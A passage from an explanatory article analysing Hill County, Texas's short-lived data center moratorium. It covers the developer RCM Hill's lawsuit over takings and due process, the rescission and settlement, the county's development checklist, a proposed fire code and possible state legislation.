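Robert Paterson, the land use professor, took a more favorable view of the county's position. He told The Texas Tribune that the law was unclear because Texas had no "good test case," but that the county was on "good grounds" because its moratorium had an end date and its leaders had cited public health and safety. Those features help show that a restriction is reasonable, which would have mattered a great deal if a city had adopted the order, but they do not give a county a power it lacks.

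As a legal defense, Brassell's remark that he had "no other mechanism but this" has the same weakness. It works better as an argument for changing the law, and he largely used it that way. He told the meeting that the vote would be "a shot across the bow" to make the state either regulate data centers or let counties do it.

The officials' own statements also made the county harder to defend. RCM Hill quoted Brassell as saying "it's illegal" before he voted for the order. When Hawkins said he wanted to stop data centers the right way, Holcomb replied that there was no right way, because it was against the law. Someone then asked Holmes whether different wording would help. He answered, "You can revise it however you want," and repeated that he did not believe they had the authority.

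These remarks would have made it hard for the county to claim later that it had acted on an honest reading of the statutes. They could not settle what the law was, since commissioners can be wrong about their powers.

Some residents thought a better order would have survived, and Linda Pauley told KXXV that the county could have avoided the lawsuit by copying Van Zandt County's February moratorium on green energy projects. It is unclear how that order differed from Hill County's. A halt on green energy projects would seem to raise the same question of authority, so Van Zandt County may simply not have faced a developer willing to sue.

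### What RCM Hill could have won

RCM Hill brought seven claims under federal and Texas law. It asked the court to declare the moratorium void, block its enforcement, and award the company money.

RCM Hill could win only the court order with its argument about county powers. Under Texas law, a court can generally stop officials from acting ultra vires, or beyond their legal powers, but a person they have harmed cannot collect damages for past acts. To get money, the company had to show that the county had taken its property or denied it due process.

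The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rule can amount to a taking even if the government never occupies the land. Courts usually find a taking if the rule removes all of the property's economic value. Otherwise they apply a test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 US Supreme Court case about a proposed tower above a New York railway station. Under that test, they weigh the rule's economic impact, how much it interfered with the owner's reasonable investment plans, and the character of the government's action.

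RCM Hill claimed a taking on both grounds. The claim of total loss was weak because the land could still be farmed. Courts judge such a claim by the value the property has left, so a high purchase price does not establish a total loss.

The company's most useful precedent was *First English*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1987. Los Angeles County had banned construction in a canyon that had flooded, where a church owned a campground. The court held that if a rule deprives an owner of all use of a property, the government owes compensation for the time the rule was in force, even if it later withdraws the rule. But it did not decide whether the ban was a taking, and a California court later found that it was not.

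*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) was much less helpful to RCM Hill. A regional planning agency had halted most construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan to protect the water. The Supreme Court rejected the landowners' argument that a total ban is automatically a taking for as long as it lasts, reasoning that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. It said courts should judge such bans under the *Penn Central* test, but suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism.

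Hill County's order was limited to 12 months, just within that period, and lasted only 23 days. Under *Penn Central*, RCM Hill's strongest argument would have been its investment plans, because it had spent nearly $1 million in a county without zoning and had a letter from the county judge describing the rules. The economic impact of a 23-day pause would have been harder to prove, especially since the project had not yet missed a grid deadline.

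RCM Hill's two main arguments, that the order was void and that the county owed compensation for it, were also in some tension. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that the Takings Clause assumes the government has acted for a valid public purpose. If an action is impermissible, the remedy is to strike it down, and paying compensation cannot make it lawful. The stronger RCM Hill's proof that the order was void, the more easily the county could have argued that the court should cancel the order instead of awarding damages. RCM Hill anticipated this problem and said that the county owed compensation even though it had acted without authority.

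RCM Hill made better use of the commissioners' remarks in its due process claim. It argued that officials who knowingly adopt an illegal rule behave in a way that "shocks the conscience," the demanding standard courts often apply. It also complained that it had no meaningful chance to be heard. That complaint was doubtful, because governments do not normally have to give each affected company a separate hearing before adopting a general rule, and the commissioners had listened to the public for almost four hours.

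Both claims depended on RCM Hill having property for the county to take. RCM Hill did not own the land yet. A contract to buy land can count as property, but a place in ERCOT's study less clearly does, because ERCOT could still have allotted the project little or no power.

### Whether rescission ended the claim for damages

Rescinding the order left almost nothing for a court to block, but it did not end the claim for damages. RCM Hill argued that the harm occurred as soon as the commissioners adopted the moratorium, and *First English* supports the view that a government still owes compensation for a taking after repealing the measure that caused it. The company had also asked for nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes a violation of rights. The Supreme Court held in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) that such a request can allow a case to continue after the government drops the policy.

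However, the rescission probably limited how much the company could win. One way to compensate for a temporary taking is to award a normal rate of return on the lost value for the time the rule was in force. The gap between the company's purchase price and the farmland value was about $74 million. At 8 percent a year, the return on that sum for 23 days would be about $370,000. Even that may be too high, because much of the extra value belonged to the farmers who were selling. To support a claim near $100 million, the company needed to prove that the moratorium had permanently ruined the project.

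### The vote to rescind and the settlement

Residents again spoke at length on June 4, asking the commissioners to keep the moratorium. After the commissioners met privately with their lawyers, Lake moved to rescind it and Hawkins seconded the motion, according to The Lakelander. Both had opposed the moratorium in May. All five members of the court voted to rescind it.

"We tried," Crumpton said, and then, like Holcomb, cited the county's liability. The Lakelander's *Pct 3 commissioners resignation accepted* (2026) reported that Crumpton also spoke kindly of Lake and Hawkins, saying they had voted no in May to protect the county.

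RCM Hill had sued Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton as well as the county, and its due process claim sought damages from them personally. That probably added to the pressure on them, though none of the three is known to have given it as a reason for changing his vote. The company conceded that legislative immunity, which protects officials from being sued over their votes, might cover them.

K&L Gates wrote that the county's haste "appears to validate" RCM Hill's argument about county powers. The haste is some evidence that the county expected to lose, but a rural county facing a nine-figure claim might well have backed down even with a good defense. Holmes's advice before the vote is better evidence that the defense was weak.

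On June 9, Holmes said that RCM Hill had given no sign of dropping the case. Law360's *RCM Hill, LLC v. Hill County et al* (2026) lists Christopher R. Wolfe as the judge in the case, number 6:26-cv-00340 in the federal court for the Western District of Texas. The company withdrew its suit on a Monday in mid-July, probably July 13, which would have been three days after its first grid deadline.

Brassell told KXXV that the $100,000 for the company's attorney fees would come from a contingency fund and that no services would suffer, but said the suit still felt "like a loss in many ways."

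The settlement was a reasonable bargain for both sides. A company that wins a constitutional case can usually make the government pay its attorney fees, but it generally cannot if the government backs down before a court rules. RCM Hill would have had to keep fighting over damages to recover those fees, and the county could easily have spent more than $100,000 defending itself.

It also meant that Texas still had no test case, so another county could adopt a moratorium with no court decision against it, though it would face the same statutes and attorney general's opinion.

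### What the checklist asks for

The commissioners described the development checklist as a win, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*. It applies to data centers, battery storage, power plants, renewable energy and other large developments. A developer has to submit a package of documents covering:

- who owns the project, and its site plan
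- water use, wastewater and drainage
- roads and electrical infrastructure
- air emissions, noise and lighting
- hazardous materials and emergency plans
- environmental studies and economic effects

The developer must also provide technical studies of the project's effects on groundwater, flooding, emergency services and neighboring properties, among other things. After hearing from residents on June 4, the commissioners decided to add projected water use during construction, an evacuation plan and public notice through signs and newspapers to the checklist.

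Hill County has few staff who could check a study of groundwater or a large electrical system, so the developer must put money in escrow to pay outside engineers to review the plans for the county. The commissioners voted the same day to invite proposals from engineering firms. The escrow requirement may be the most useful part of the checklist, because without it the commissioners would have to rely on studies that the developer chose and paid for.

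Brassell told Goldenstein that the checklist had a stronger legal basis than the moratorium and drew its authority from various state statutes. He was probably right that its basis was stronger, since the checklist does not forbid anything. But K&L Gates noted that questions remained about the county's power to impose it. The rule in *Hollins* also applies to paperwork, so the county needs a statute authorizing each item it makes mandatory.

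### Developers who ask the county for nothing

The policy requires a developer to submit its checklist package before it requests a county approval, a tax abatement, an agreement about roads or infrastructure, approval to subdivide land, or any other discretionary action. A developer that requests none of these does not have to submit the package.

How much the county can insist on depends on what the developer wants.

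| What the developer might want | When it could do without | Can the county insist on the full package? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax abatement | If it will pay full property tax | Yes, because the county is free to refuse |
| Road use agreement | If its trucks can use state highways, or county roads as they are | Probably |
| Approval to subdivide land | If it buys whole tracts and does not divide them | Doubtful |
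| Septic permit | If it has another lawful way to treat its sewage | Doubtful |

The county's position is strongest on tax abatements. It never has to grant one, so it can refuse to consider a request until the developer supplies every study on the list.

Subdivision approvals and septic permits are different because a county generally has to approve an application that meets the rules. For a subdivision, state law lets the county demand only documents related to requirements the law already authorizes. A developer could reasonably object to paying for a noise study to get a septic permit. Developers would have to follow the county's separate subdivision rules with or without the checklist. Those rules have been in force since March 2025, according to Hill County's website.

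Road agreements may be the county's best opportunity, because construction trucks can destroy a rural road. The Lakelander reported that at the June 9 meeting, the commissioners accepted $50,000 from 3W Solar for work on a county road under an agreement with the company. Holcomb had opposed 3W Solar's tax abatement, but he said the company had done a good job with the roads and had upgraded a second one. A data center developer might want a similar agreement to ensure its trucks could reach the site.

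RCM Hill could probably have avoided most of the checklist. Its four tracts are adjacent, so the company might not have needed to divide any land, and Brassell mentioned only a septic permit in the letter. If RCM Hill also did without a tax abatement and a road agreement, it could have built one of the largest data centers in Texas without giving the county any studies.

Nexus is a more practical example because it is already building. It gave up its request for a tax abatement before the checklist existed, and it registers its buildings with the state, not the county. The checklist does not apply to its construction project, the largest in the county, unless Nexus needs a new agreement or approval.

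The checklist could discourage developers from talking to the commissioners. A company that wants a road agreement has to disclose its plans and pay for studies and the county's engineers, while a company that asks for nothing avoids all of that. The county would then learn little about the developers it has the most reason to worry about. For a large project, though, an abatement could be worth far more than the studies cost, so some developers would still have a good reason to comply.

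Even when the checklist applies, it does not let the county stop a project. The commissioners could refuse a tax abatement because of a worrying groundwater study, but the developer could still pay its taxes and build.

The county also has powers that do not depend on a request. On June 9 the commissioners set a 35 mph speed limit on HCR 3369, the county road beside the Nexus site. The Lakelander did not link the limit to Nexus, and nobody spoke at the hearing.

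### The fire code and the volunteer departments

A fire code could give the county more control than the checklist. In Texas, a county can adopt one if it has more than 250,000 people or borders a county that does. Hill County is much smaller, but it borders McLennan County, which includes Waco and had more than 250,000 people in the 2020 census. Under a county fire code, anyone constructing a commercial building outside city limits generally needs a permit. The county would therefore learn about a data center before construction, even if the developer hadn't asked the county for anything.

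A developer that met the code would be entitled to build, so the permit would not give the county a veto. But the code would set actual safety requirements, and the county could inspect the work. In May the commissioners had supported hiring a fire marshal, partly for this reason. By June the state fire marshal's office had told the county it was ready to help.

Firefighters objected to the national fire safety standards the commissioners were considering. Greg Brown, president of Emergency Services District 1, told the commissioners on June 4 that the standards could also impose requirements on fire departments. He said volunteer departments would have to buy expensive equipment and meet training and physical fitness rules, which could force those with older members to close. He also said volunteer departments' insurance costs could double or triple.

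Brown was arguing against the proposal, and his forecast that about five departments would close within six months is hard to check. But such closures would have defeated the proposal's purpose, because much of the concern about data center fires came from people who have only volunteer firefighters and would be worse off without them.

The commissioners postponed the decision and turned to international model codes, which they could amend to suit local conditions. Brassell said these codes focus more on development than on fire departments. He had been talking to officials in Johnson and Ellis counties, which were preparing their own amended versions. That approach seems to answer Brown's objection if Hill County adopts only the rules for buildings. There is no public sign that the county had adopted a fire code by December 2026.

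### The checklist since June

As of December 2026, no data center developer is publicly known to have submitted a package under the checklist, and the county does not appear to have announced which engineers would review one. Belefanti (2026) reported in *Hill County Commissioners take no action on data centers; ESD Commissioners resign* that the commissioners took no action on data centers at their June 23 meeting. The resignations in the headline were at an emergency services district, and there is no evidence that the fire code dispute caused them.

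The closest thing to a test of the checklist came in July, when the solar company Gransolar withdrew its request for a tax abatement, which the checklist covers. Pauley credited the commissioners, who she said had "stood their ground." The checklist may have made such requests more burdensome, but Nexus had withdrawn a similar request in April without it, so opposition from residents and commissioners could have been enough.

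Brassell said in June that some developers were still contacting the county about their projects (Lee, 2026, *Texas county lifts data center ban after lawsuit*). The publicity around the moratorium is a more likely explanation than the checklist, which had existed for only a few days. Brassell said in July that the county had also learned of several projects through the lawsuit.

### What the state might change in 2027

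Only the legislature can give counties the power Hill County tried to use, and by July Governor Abbott was moving toward state regulation instead.

Huff (2026), in *A data center proposed at a quiet corner of East Texas*, reported that Abbott had called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods. He also recommended that legislators consider:

- requiring new data centers to add power generation to the grid
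- requiring closed-loop water systems, which reuse the same cooling water
- requiring reports on electricity and water use
- setting standards that address community concerns

As Huff pointed out, none of these recommendations would let a county stop a project. Some would give Hill County's residents part of what they wanted, though. Reports on water use would supply figures that the county can get through its checklist only from developers who need something from it. A closed-loop rule would address the most common complaint at the May meeting. The effect of a ban would depend on how legislators defined a rural neighborhood. A broad definition might cover the Abbott Land Holdings site, which is a mile from homes in downtown Abbott, but a narrow one might exclude every known site in the county.

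Other state politicians have been more sympathetic to a halt. Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller called for a pause on data center construction, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hill County Rescinds Moratorium on Data Center Construction*, and two legislators sided with Hood County's residents after Bettencourt's letter. But a bill to let counties impose moratoriums would probably have to pass through the Senate's local government committee, which Bettencourt chaired when he asked Paxton to investigate counties that tried to impose them.
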